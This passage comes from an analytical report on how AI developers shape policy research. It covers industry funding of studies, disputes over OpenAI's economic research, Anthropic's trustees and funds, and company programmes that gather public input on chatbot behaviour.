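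Both models assume that there is a right answer, which limits their use for AI policy. Whether a developer should pay for harm it could not have foreseen depends partly on values, so there is no success rate for researchers to get wrong. The models apply better to factual questions, such as how AI affects employment. An economist can measure within weeks how many minutes AI saves a worker on a task, but the effect on jobs may take years to appear. A developer that funded only the quick studies could give policymakers an overly favorable picture even if every result were accurate. No one has shown that developers do this. The models also leave out rival funders, and AI policy has several, including foundations that worry about AI and developers that disagree with one another.

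### The dispute over OpenAI's economic research

A company can influence outside researchers through selection, but it has more direct control over its own staff. Two former OpenAI employees have complained about how the company used that control.

Miles Brundage led OpenAI's policy research and later its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for much more capable AI. He resigned in October 2024. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that OpenAI had become so high-profile, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on every topic he thought important. He wrote that the constraints had become "too much" for him, but also that some constraints are reasonable for a company and that he had helped write OpenAI's. Later press accounts tend to omit that qualification. He also wanted to be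 less biased, and he wrote that people are right to question policy ideas from industry because of its financial conflicts of interest.

Fortune (2024) treated the break-up of Brundage's AGI Readiness team as another sign that OpenAI was paying less attention to safety. The break-up also changed who managed the company's economists, who had until recently belonged to that team. OpenAI moved them under its new chief economist, Aaron Chatterji. He reports to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer and a former political operative for Bill Clinton, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, which summarises reporting by WIRED. The economists therefore went from a team run by a policy researcher to a part of the company that deals with governments.

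Tom Cunningham, one of those economists, left OpenAI in September 2025. He now works at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and his staff profile there, *Tom Cunningham*, notes that he had co-authored research on how people use ChatGPT. In December 2025 WIRED, relying on four unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI had grown more guarded about publishing research on AI's economic harms. According to eWeek's summary of that report, *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), Cunningham had told colleagues in a farewell message that the team was torn between serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". At least one other member of the team had also left.

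Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded in an internal message obtained by WIRED that he did not think the company should avoid hard subjects. But he wrote that OpenAI was "not just a research institution" and that, because it puts AI into the world, people expect it to take responsibility for the outcomes. A spokesman, Rob Friedlander, denied that OpenAI suppressed research and told WIRED that it had expanded its economic work since hiring Chatterji.

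Cunningham's message deserves some weight, because he had done the work and was writing to colleagues rather than to the press. But only fragments of it are public, and the summaries differ. Gizmodo reports that he said the team was more or less an advocacy arm, while eWeek reports that he described a tension between two roles, which is a milder charge. Neither summary identifies a finding that OpenAI withheld. Friedlander's reply doesn't settle much either, because a team can grow and publish more while still holding back results that would embarrass the company. Kwon's message could mean that OpenAI should publish problems together with remedies, or that it should wait until it has a remedy. A list of the studies the team began, with what became of each, would answer most of these questions.

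A company can also benefit from publishing bad news. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has repeatedly warned that AI could automate large amounts of white-collar work. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear as part of a regulatory capture strategy. Critics of either company need evidence beyond the tone of its message, such as a gap between what its researchers found and what it released.

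### What researchers have measured

Bak-Coleman and colleagues' 2025 article argues mostly from examples, but it also counts papers that disclose Meta's funding. Meta's research blog named more than a thousand recipients of its grants or fellowships, yet a search of OpenAlex, a database of scholarly work, found only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledged Meta's funding. The gap suggests that some recipients did not disclose the money, but it doesn't show how many, because one recipient may have written several papers and another none.

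The main analysis in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* covers 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022, sorted by the funders each paper acknowledges.

| Funding acknowledged | Papers | Share of papers | Median citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 4,801 | 10% | 86 |
| Government or non-profit only | 25,190 | 51% | 44 |
| None | 19,820 | 40% | 10 |

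A typical industry-funded paper thus had about twice as many citations as one with other funding. The paper also reports that 12% of industry-funded papers had high impact, compared with 4% and 2% in the other groups, but these percentages are misleading because each is the group's h5-index divided by its number of papers. The h5-index is the largest number *h* such that *h* papers have at least *h* citations each. It grows more slowly than the number of papers, so dividing by that number favors the smallest group. The link between funding type and citations is also weak. The reported correlation of 0.133 means that funding explains under 2% of the variation in citations (the square of the correlation), not 13.3% as the paper states.

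Industry-funded papers cited each other slightly more than other papers cited them. But papers with government or non-profit funding, and papers with no funding, tended even more strongly to cite their own group. The evidence that industry-funded papers are insular is therefore weaker than the phrase "greater insularity" in the full title implies.

These are technical papers, and companies release tools that thousands of researchers then cite. Think-tank reports have no obvious equivalent. The most relevant result for policy research is the share of papers that companies funded. If developers funded only a tenth of policy research, critics would need to carefully defend their first premise, that developers fund a significant part of it. But a tenth is a minimum even for technical papers, since some authors don't acknowledge their funders. An earlier study, closer to the subject and cited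 in the paper, found that 59% of papers on AI's ethical and social implications in leading journals had at least one author with financial ties to large technology companies.

The closest parallel to AI policy may be research on social media, where scholars also study companies that hold the data and pay for some of the work. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 papers by 1,210 authors in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They looked for authors who had been funded or employed by Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, or had collaborated with those companies' staff, within the journals' disclosure window of three to five years. They found such ties for 49% of the papers, but the paper itself revealed a tie in only 20% of cases. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had ties.

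Only 21% of the authors had any tie to industry, and a tenth of them accounted for 79% of the years of industry support. Authors with six or more papers in the set almost always had a tie. About a third of the academic editors also had ties, as did 30% of the 82 peer reviewers who had agreed to be named. Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that about 80% of the papers had a tie to industry somewhere among authors, editors and reviewers. That figure is less certain than the 49%, because it depends on anonymous reviewers resembling the few who gave their names.

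To look for a skew in topics, Bak-Coleman and colleagues also used the papers' citations to sort them into five subjects. Industry ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms work. The misinformation papers received half as many citations each, but there were nearly twice as many of them, so the two subjects had similar total citations. This resembles the example of the 100 researchers, in which volume gave adaptation its larger share.

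This doesn't prove that industry money caused the skew. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that companies may have changed what researchers study or supported people who already studied those topics, and that researchers may attract industry ties because they are prominent. The study also defines a "tie" broadly, so a paper about X counts if one of its authors wrote something with a Google employee two years earlier. But the search missed many ties. When the researchers checked editors' CVs, they found that public records had revealed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor.

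Google, Meta and Microsoft also fund AI research, so some of the same habits of disclosure may carry over. The 49% figure can't be applied to AI policy research, because it describes social science in a few elite journals, while much AI policy research appears in reports that no journal editor handles. But someone could apply the same method to several hundred think-tank reports on AI, sorting them by subject and checking whether those on liability have fewer industry ties than those on worker adaptation.

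### Trustees and donors

Such a search would miss ties between a developer and the people who run a research institute. The clearest examples involve Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of outsiders meant to hold the company to its mission. The trust can choose four of the company's seven directors and block some major decisions, under terms Anthropic has not fully disclosed, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article.

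Several trustees have held senior posts in policy research. Richard Fontaine is chief executive of the Center for a New American Security. The former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, who joined in July 2026, is a fellow at the Brookings Institution. Anthropic announced that he would also advise on its economic research. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace when he became a trustee in January 2026. Anthropic (2026) noted that he also chaired the board of the Hewlett Foundation, a large grant-maker, and had helped to lead California's working group on frontier AI models. All three think tanks were among the first recipients of Google's Digital Futures money, so each has had links to both Google and Anthropic, which are competitors.

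Cuéllar left the trust in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). Within eight months he had gone from running a think tank to overseeing a developer to working for it. When he became a trustee, he planned to return to Stanford, so nothing suggests he expected the Anthropic job while he was at Carnegie. Still, other think-tank leaders can see from his move that such jobs exist.

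Some of these ties are more worrying than others. A chief executive can influence which scholars a think tank hires and which subjects it takes up, whereas a fellow such as Bernanke mostly controls his own work. The trustees' role also complicates the charge, because their job is to restrain Anthropic rather than promote it. But there is a selection effect here too, even without pressure on anyone. Someone who thinks no company should be building advanced AI would be unlikely to accept a seat, so the trust will tend to attract people who broadly accept the company's project.

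Money from founders and employees is harder to trace than a corporate grant. At the $965 billion valuation investors gave Anthropic in May 2026, a 0.01% stake would have been worth about $96 million, nearly three times what Google has committed to its think-tank fund. An institute could depend on gifts from a developer's staff and still truthfully report that it had taken nothing from the developer. OpenAI already distinguishes Brockman's personal political donations from its own.

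Whether a donor still owns shares in an AI developer matters more than whether the money is personal or corporate. A donor whose fortune depends on the developer's share price would lose money if a strict liability law reduced the company's value. The distinction between personal and corporate money still has some merit, because a founder may hold sincere views that conflict with the company's interests and may pay for research that supports them. An institute that wanted to be open about its funding would therefore have to disclose whether its donors still own shares, as well as whether each gift came from a company or a person.

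Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. Kahn reports that the fund will give to philanthropic organisations and may help people harmed by AI, such as workers who have lost their jobs. At the May valuation, that stake would be worth about $48 billion. Anthropic may never spend any of this on policy research. But a thousandth of it would exceed Google's whole fund, and if that much went to think tanks, the people choosing the recipients would have considerable power over what the field studies.

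People with such ties often reply that few people understand both advanced AI and government. Excluding everyone with a link to a developer might leave regulators with worse advice. Bak-Coleman and colleagues' 2026 study gives this reply some support, since even they disclose that two of them are affiliated with a research centre that has received money and computing credits from Microsoft. Anthropic makes a similar case for its trustees. It says that it looks for expertise, and that trustees own no shares, take no part of the profits and are paid only for their time and service.

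Others object that a tie doesn't show influence. Holman and Bruner quote industry scientists who call distrust of their work irrational, because they trained at the same universities as everyone else and have the same integrity. That is a good answer to an accusation of dishonesty, but it doesn't address the argument from selection, which assumes that every researcher is honest. To show influence, a critic would have to find a change, for example, by comparing what Fontaine's think tank published on AI before and after he became a trustee, especially on questions where Anthropic's interests differ from those of other developers.

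The scarcity argument is a good reason for Anthropic to seek Fontaine's advice and for Congress to listen to him, but a weaker reason for one person to oversee a developer while running a think tank that writes about AI policy. Anthropic could reply that few people would give up a full-time job for a part-time seat on a trust.

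## Programmes on public input into AI behaviour

Since 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have paid for work on democratic input, meaning any structured way for members of the public to influence how AI systems behave or are governed.

A company that asks 1,000 people how its chatbot should handle medical questions could be offering them any of four things. It can hear their views without committing to anything. It can ask for their advice and promise to consider it. It can hold a vote, which produces a definite result. Or it can agree to be bound by what they decide, even if it disagrees.

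People can easily mistake having a vote for having power. Arnstein's *Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) describes a meeting in New Haven where officials asked 300 people to raise their hands for or against each part of a funding proposal. The residents had played no part in writing it, and they were asked questions like whether they wanted a health clinic, which an observer compared to asking who favours motherhood.

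Sherry Arnstein had been an adviser on citizen participation at the US housing department, and she wrote the article to sort real influence from the imitation. Her ladder has eight rungs:

| Rungs | Arnstein's category | What participants get |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation, therapy | Non-participation | Officials "educate" or "cure" them |
| Informing, consultation | Tokenism | Information, then a hearing |
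| Placation | Tokenism | A chance to advise, while officials keep the right to decide |
| Partnership, delegated power, citizen control | Citizen power | Negotiation with officials, then a majority of the seats or full control |

Arnstein admitted that the ladder was a simplification and meant it to be provocative. Consultation, one of the lower rungs, can still change a plan. In Denver, planners saw that local shopkeepers overcharged poor residents and assumed the residents needed lessons in how to shop. The residents explained that those shopkeepers also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the planners agreed to set up credit institutions instead.

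Arnstein's examples come from federal programmes, which spent public money on the neighbourhoods concerned. A chatbot company owes its users less than a government owes its citizens, and a dissatisfied user can switch to a rival. But Arnstein expected people to make the same demands of big business before long, and her ladder of citizen participation is still a good way to check what a company is offering.

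### OpenAI's ten grants

In May 2023 OpenAI's non-profit arm offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in democratic ways to decide what rules AI systems should follow. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) defined a democratic process as one in which a broadly representative group exchanges opinions, deliberates and reaches a decision by a transparent method. Each team had to involve at least 500 people, publish a report by October and release its code under an open-source licence.

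OpenAI suggested eight questions in its call for proposals, including how far a chatbot should adapt to a user's tastes, when it should give medical or legal advice, and whether an image generator asked for "a CEO" should produce a diverse set of people. Teams could also write their own questions, but OpenAI limited the scope to model behaviour because it could test a recommendation about behaviour by changing a model and comparing the two versions. It acknowledged that this left out other subjects a democratic process could address, such as economic impact and the distribution of benefits.

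OpenAI also said openly that the experiments were "not (at least for now) intended to be binding for decisions", and that it saw them as a complement to government regulation rather than a substitute. It cared more about finding better ways to gather public input than about the answers themselves. The grants therefore placed no participants above the middle of Arnstein's ladder, and applicants knew this from the start.

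OpenAI's grant programme for democratic input into AI drew nearly 1,000 applicants from 113 countries. According to *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), a committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts in democratic governance chose ten teams, though far more were qualified. The winning teams had members from 12 countries and backgrounds ranging from law and journalism to peace-building. Two of the teams published papers that explain their methods in enough detail to follow.

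### Five statements for 100 people

An ordinary election needs a fixed list of options, but nobody can list every possible rule for a chatbot in advance. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) therefore used a language model to write the options after participants had given their views. They asked how far chatbots should personalise their answers, which was one of the questions on a list from OpenAI.

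They recruited 100 US residents, who answered four questions in their own words and rated six example statements. The aim was to produce five statements that between them represented everybody, each standing for 20 people. The procedure went like this:

1. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, wrote candidate statements based on the participants' answers.
2. It predicted how each participant would rate each candidate.
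3. The program chose the candidate whose 20th-highest predicted rating was highest.
4. It set aside the 20 people who were predicted to like that statement most, and repeated the process with the remaining 80, then 60, and so on.

In the third step, the program looks for the statement *α* that maximises the 20th-largest *u*ᵢ(*α*) among the people it has not yet represented, where *u*ᵢ(*α*) is person *i*'s rating of *α*. Maximising the highest rating would produce a statement that delights one person and perhaps nobody else, while maximising the lowest would produce one too bland for anyone to object to. GPT-4 still tended to write bland statements for large groups, and Fish and colleagues got better ones by having it write for small groups of like-minded people.

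The procedure is provably fair in a specific sense, provided that the model writes and predicts perfectly. If 20 people would all rate some possible statement at least 3, the procedure must give at least one of them a statement that they rate 3 or higher. This holds for every statement that anyone could write, including those the program never considered. The guarantee is modest, since it protects only one member of the group, and GPT-4's predictions were good but imperfect.

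Four of the five final statements were about privacy and users' control over their data, and the fifth was about not misleading people. Fish and colleagues then showed all five to a new sample of 100 US residents and matched each person to one statement. Seventy-five said their statement captured their opinion "perfectly" and 18 said "mostly".

That 93% is less impressive than it looks, because the statements are hard to disagree with. One of the six examples in the first survey said that chatbots should always let users opt out of personalisation. GPT-4 had written it without seeing any participant's answers, yet 49 of the first 100 people said it captured their view perfectly. The 75 should therefore be compared with something like 49, although a person choosing among five statements has a better chance of finding a match. The method also handled the answers as intended. It gave four of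 the five statements to privacy and user control, which seems fair because 72 of the first 100 participants had raised one of those themes without prompting.

### Writing a policy that both parties accept

Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, wanted a single policy with broad support. They drew on peace negotiations, where mediators begin by looking for common ground, and on Remesh, an online platform that peace-builders have used for large group discussions. Each run of their process had five steps:

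1. Between 250 and 300 people, chosen to match the US population, learned about an issue, wrote answers to open questions and voted on one another's answers. Nobody could read them all, so software estimated the missing votes.
2. A program picked out the answers with the most support across social divides. GPT-4 turned these into policy clauses, and the organisers chose which ones to keep.
3. Experts suggested revisions.
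4. A second group of 250 to 300 people commented, and the organisers revised the policy again.
5. A further 1,000 people voted on each clause and on the policy as a whole.

In the second step, the program ranked each answer by its support in the group that liked it least. Suppose 90% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans agree with one answer, while 66% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans agree with another. If the two groups are the same size, the first answer has more support overall, at 70% against 65%. But the second ranks higher because its lowest support is 64%, compared with 50% for the first.

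Konya and colleagues ran the process three times. Each run took about two weeks and cost around $10,000 in participant payments, whereas a citizens' assembly can take months and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more.

| Issue | Overall support | Support in the least favourable demographic group |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 75% | 70% |
| Wars and conflicts | 81% | 75% |
| Vaccines | 78% | 72% |

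The vaccine result is the most surprising, because Konya and colleagues chose the subject to see whether the process would fail. One clause required the chatbot to trust medical journals over pharmaceutical companies when the two disagreed.

But the final vote offered no rival policy, so the percentages show that people found the guidelines acceptable, not that they preferred them to what OpenAI would have written. Support also rose every time participants went through a policy clause by clause before voting again. Konya and colleagues treat this as basic evidence of deliberation, though people may simply come to like a document they have spent time on. OpenAI reported that some of the ten teams found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI than others, and more enthusiastic about what models did. Many teams also found that opinions changed often, even from one day to the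 next, which is a problem for a company that hopes to consult the public once and rely on the result.

The organisers also had a lot of discretion over what to teach participants, which experts to invite and which clauses to keep. Konya and colleagues warn that a biased organiser could damage the legitimacy of the result.

### What the companies did with the answers

In response to the grants, OpenAI formed a team called Collective Alignment to build public input into its models. Anthropic and Meta ran their own projects. Each company decided what would happen to its released products.

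| Programme | Participants | Change to a released product |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's collective alignment survey, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Several edits to the rules for its models |
| Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | 1,002 US adults | One principle, on disability |
| Meta's forums on generative AI, 2023 to 2025 | 2,935 people in nine countries | None named |

OpenAI's survey concerned its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), each participant saw five to 20 prompts that OpenAI had selected, ranked four possible answers to each, and gave reasons. Participants didn't read the Model Spec itself. GPT-5 Thinking, an OpenAI model, then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec so that the researchers could see where the public's views differed from the document.

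Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. The 80% figure is hard to interpret because OpenAI had already trained the model on human preference data, so the agreement might have nothing to do with the Model Spec.

Researchers turned the disagreements into proposed edits, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. The reviewers had reason to be careful, since a participant judging one political answer at a time has no cause to think about whether the same rule would permit mass manipulation. But OpenAI also wrote that it was less likely to adopt changes to the parts of the Model Spec with higher authority, so the public had the least influence over the rules that matter most. OpenAI also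 did not ask participants whether the edits reflected what they had meant.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* attribute several improvements to the Model Spec in September 2025 to the process. The notes on the next three revisions, the latest from August 2026, do not mention public input and deal largely with mental health and teenage users. The research has continued, however. In January 2026, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, released a dataset that records people's preferences and the values behind them. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* still said that the company was investing in collective alignment.

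Anthropic gave the public more control, but over a model it did not release. The company trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a list of written principles. During training, a model compares two possible responses and picks the one that better fits a principle. Anthropic's staff wrote the original list. In 2023 they worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research group that also partnered with OpenAI, to get a list from the public.

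Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe how participants used Polis, an online platform on which people vote on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The Collective Intelligence Project removed duplicates, nonsense and anything it considered irrelevant, which left 275. The software then divided voters into two groups with different patterns of opinion, and scored each statement by multiplying the share of each group that agreed with it:

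score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

A statement needed a score of about 0.723 to get into the public constitution. One that 90% of one group and 81% of the other agreed with scored 0.729 and passed, while one with 98% and 70% agreement scored 0.686 and failed, despite having almost the same average support. Huang and colleagues chose the cut-off only so that the public constitution would have as many distinct ideas as Anthropic's own, which had 95.

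About half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on making the chatbot accessible to people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues trained a small model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two models did equally well on language and mathematics tests. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, although Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* calls the difference small. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why it was real, while the other refused to answer.

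The two accounts of the project differ on one result. Anthropic reports that people found both models equally harmless. Huang and colleagues report a gap of 22 points in favour of Anthropic's version on the Elo scale, used for chess ratings, and describe it as only just statistically significant. With that gap, Anthropic's version would win about 53 comparisons out of 100, so the difference hardly matters in practice.

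The public's votes came close to binding the company in training this experimental model, since whatever passed the threshold was used. Anthropic was free to choose which results, if any, to apply to its released products. It stated in the model card for Claude 3, released in March 2024, that it had added one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights.

Meta's Community Forums involve the most discussion. Participants read background material, talk in groups of eight to ten on a platform run by Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, and put questions to experts. They fill in the same survey before and after so that researchers can see how their opinions have changed. The 2023 forum covered the principles that should guide chatbots. The lab's *Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* describes one in October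 2024 on how AI agents should interact with people. At a third, in November 2025, 503 people in India and the United States considered how AI agents should be used.

Stanford publishes the results, but Meta's teams decide what to do about them. Meta promises to report on the effects of each forum. As of March 2026, its programme page named one product change, a tool that automatically detects speech in virtual worlds. That change came from a 2022 forum on bullying and did not involve chatbots. In the months after the 2023 forum, a Meta representative told Democracy Technologies that the company's commitment was "very real" but that it was still working out how to bring such input into its systems, and the public record suggests that it was still working this out more than two years later.

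### The questions that nobody put to the public

Almost all of this work concerns how an AI system should behave towards its users. It does not cover whether a company should build a more powerful system, who should own it, or who should pay when it causes harm. People who object to developing these systems at all can take part only by helping to improve the product.

Arnstein saw the same thing happen in poor neighbourhoods. Repeated surveys found that mothers most wanted small playgrounds for their children. But most of them had answered without knowing what else was available, and Arnstein suspected that they would have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known that free health insurance was possible. The problem was the list of options, even though the surveys and the answers were honest.

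A developer's call for proposals can set researchers' agenda in the same way, as OpenAI's did here. Fish and colleagues took a question from OpenAI's list, and medical advice, one of Konya and colleagues' three subjects, was also on it. Meta's 2025 forum asked where users saw the most value in AI agents, which is close to market research.

Some participants tried to widen the subject. One person in the Anthropic project proposed keeping AI away from people with criminal records and designing it to limit illegal uses, which raised the question of who should have access to the technology. The moderators removed the proposal, and Anthropic lists that decision among the judgement calls with which reasonable people could disagree.

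Even an open list of questions would not entirely solve the problem, because the methods select statements that have broad support. The public constitution left out both a statement that AI should put the common good before individual rights and one that it should put individual liberty before collective welfare, because neither had enough support in both groups. Liability and ownership divide people in much the same way, because one side's gain is the other's loss. A process that discards whatever a large minority dislikes will tend to discard those subjects too. Konya and colleagues concede that their process does not directly handle cases where there is no consensus but somebody still has to decide.

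Research on public input is also cheap for a developer. OpenAI spent $1 million on the grants and could ignore every recommendation, whereas a law like SB 1047, which it opposed, could cost it far more. This difference is consistent with the critics' claim that the favoured ways of framing regulation suit the funders. It is much weaker evidence that the grants displaced other research, since people who study voting systems and peace negotiations would probably not have been writing about liability without them.

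Defenders of the programmes can reply that these were prototypes, which was a good answer in 2023 but has become weaker. As far as Huang and colleagues know, nobody had trained a large language model on principles from the public before, and it made sense to begin with something researchers could test in a few months. OpenAI called its grants a first step and wrote that decisions about deploying the most powerful systems "must have strong public oversight". Newer programmes have larger or more international samples and better tools, but the public still only advises, and mostly on the same subject.

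Public input did change the Model Spec and Claude 3, which is another reply to critics who call the programmes pure theatre. These changes resemble what happened in Denver, where officials listened and altered their plans. But they were small, and in each case the company chose which changes it was willing to make.

The best reply is that developers should not be the ones who put the larger questions to the public. Few people would trust a public vote that OpenAI held on its own liability, and they would be right not to. Those decisions belong to legislatures, which can use the same methods. OpenAI required its grantees to publish their code, governments already use Polis, and Broxmeyer (2024), in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, says Meta released its results partly so that governments could use them. For about $10,000, a legislative committee could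 ask 1,500 people whether developers should pay for harm they could not have foreseen. The committee would still have to draft the law itself, because Konya and colleagues found that their process produces readable guidelines but may not work well for long or technical policies.

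## Research on jobs, growth and the distribution of gains

Research on AI's economic effects has attracted far more money than the $1 million OpenAI spent on its first grants for public input. Anthropic has committed $200 million, and the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, has committed an initial $250 million to grants and other work on the subject. Together these commitments are about two and a half times the political donations that the Campaign Legal Center counted from AI companies, executives and investors, though most of the research money has not yet been paid out.

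Critics say that studies of retraining, safety nets and tax reform treat the arrival of powerful AI as given and focus on how society should adapt. Lawmakers who read such studies, they argue, may never consider whether developers should go more slowly or pay for the damage they cause.

### From small awards to a $200 million fund

Anthropic started by publishing the Economic Index, a series of reports launched in February 2025 with data on what people use its Claude models for. The first report covered about a million conversations over seven days, and 37.2% of the queries concerned computing and mathematical work, according to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025). Anthropic also gave economists at the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute access to Claude and training in using it for research.

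In June 2025 Anthropic (2025) announced the Economic Futures Program, which combined research grants with data releases and two conferences, in Washington and London, where outsiders could present policy proposals. Anthropic set the grants at $10,000 to $50,000, plus $5,000 in API credits, and wanted findings within six months. A good economist can analyse an existing dataset with that time and money, but six months is too short to see how people who lose their jobs fare.

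Several of the questions Anthropic suggested to applicants were based on the assumption that faster AI adoption is good. For example, it asked which regulatory reforms would "unleash AI's potential for economic growth" and how policy could help small businesses adopt AI. But it also asked how tax systems should change if capital becomes more productive relative to labour.

Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (October 2025) reported a $10 million commitment to expanding the programme. The $200 million fund followed in June 2026. It was one of two new investments totalling $350 million, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Huamani reported in *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself* (2026) that the other $150 million would pay for a national fellowship programme for people early in their careers.

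Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) appeared in July and set five priorities:

1. How employers bring AI into the workplace, including whether it helps to involve workers in the design.
2. Retraining, apprenticeships and other help for people who have to change jobs.
3. Income support for people who lose work to AI, including long trials of unconditional payments.
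4. Ways to give workers a stake in AI-driven growth, and taxes that could pay for them.
5. Public spending on jobs in fields such as teaching, community health and parks.

Anthropic has mostly dropped the 2025 questions about speeding up adoption. It has also mostly dropped small awards, partly because it found it hard to manage many at once. It expects most projects to cost between $5 million and $30 million, so $200 million would pay for about seven to 40 projects of that size. It won't directly fund any project below $1 million, which is 20 times the largest award of 2025.

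Those figures affect who can apply. Anthropic accepts proposals only from institutions, and few of them can spend $5 million on one study. It also wants large randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets a programme, or ambitious pilots and evaluations, which narrows the field further. A researcher can randomise cash payments among 10,000 households but not a liability rule among the residents of one state. A law professor studying how courts should treat harm from AI needs little more than a salary and a library, and would struggle to spend $1 million. Anthropic welcomes ambitious proposals outside its five priorities, so the fund doesn't exclude liability research, but its terms make such proposals unlikely, even if nobody at Anthropic wanted that result.

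### What the Economic Index measures

The Index is the foundation of Anthropic's economic work. It works roughly like this:

1. Software takes a sample of conversations with Claude. Early reports each covered seven days, and the June 2026 report drew on samples from every day over a longer period.
2. Claude reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as whether the user wanted help with work, study or private life. Anthropic (2026) calls the resulting measures "primitives".
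3. Software matches the conversation to a task in O*NET, a US government database of what people in each occupation do.
4. Researchers see only categories and percentages, which they can compare with official figures on wages and employment.

In its June report, Anthropic (2026) found that conversations about better-paid work tended to use more tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Marketing managers earn about twice as much as editors, and conversations about their tasks used about 2.5 times as many tokens. The pattern is loose, since pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, but conversations about their tasks used only about a twentieth as many. Users also took more turns in conversations about well-paid work. Anthropic suggested that if people stay involved in the most valuable tasks, AI looks more like an addition to their labour than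 a replacement for it.

This inference is flawed because workers who have been replaced no longer appear in Claude's usage records. Those records can show how people with jobs use AI, but counting lost jobs requires payroll data. Anthropic accepts a version of this point, writing that Claude's effects will show up in employment and productivity figures as much as in its logs.

Anthropic also began to survey users in April 2026. Among about 9,700 respondents, those who delegated most to Claude were the most optimistic about their own pay and job security. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that finding, and the sample differs sharply from the workforce. About 30% of respondents worked in computing and mathematical jobs, against 4% of US workers, and only 12% were women. Anthropic discloses these figures and warns that the survey doesn't represent the general population. It also published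 less favorable results, including that more than a third of respondents put the chance that a junior colleague would lose their job within a year at over 60%.

Anthropic (2025) releases the Index's data and code under open licences, so outsiders can recompute its percentages or combine the figures with other statistics. They can't read the conversations to check whether Claude labelled them correctly, or see which analyses Anthropic ran but left out of its reports. "There is no independent source to corroborate it," the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel said of AI companies' usage reports in general, including OpenAI's, in Guo's *We still don't know how people are really using AI*.

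In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups, university laboratories at Stanford and Oxford and the evaluator METR, choose their own research questions (Anthropic, 2026). Each group studied roughly 250,000 conversations through the same tool that Anthropic's staff use. Their contracts left them free to publish inconvenient findings. The Stanford group found that in over half of conversations, users brought Claude work that affects other people or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such work for themselves.

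The pilot also showed that the method is fragile, because the answers depend heavily on how researchers word a question. Anthropic's staff refine their questions over several weeks. The outside groups couldn't, because each new attempt would have needed another privacy review. They practised on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that they could read. But WildChat's users write more casually than Claude's, and some questions that had worked there produced misleading categories on the real data. Anthropic kept all the raw conversations on its own servers. Imperial College London audited the project for privacy but did not check the accuracy of Claude's labels.

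### OpenAI's twenty ideas

OpenAI began with proposals in April 2026, when its global affairs team published *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, a 13-page paper with 20 ideas. OpenAI describes the ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory" on the web page that introduces the paper (*Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, 2026).

Eleven of the proposals in OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* are about the economy. OpenAI proposes giving workers a formal say in how employers use AI, making benefits portable between jobs, and turning productivity gains into better pay or shorter hours. Safety nets would expand automatically once disruption passed a set threshold, without waiting for Congress to vote. A "Right to AI" would treat access to models as essential infrastructure, and public-private partnerships would expand the power grid.

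Two of these ideas could cost OpenAI money. The first is to shift taxation from labour towards capital. The paper's options include higher taxes on capital gains "at the top", corporate income and lasting returns from AI, as well as "taxes related to automated labor" (Fortune, 2026). The second is a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a share in AI-driven growth. AI companies would provide part of its initial funding, according to The Next Web (2026).

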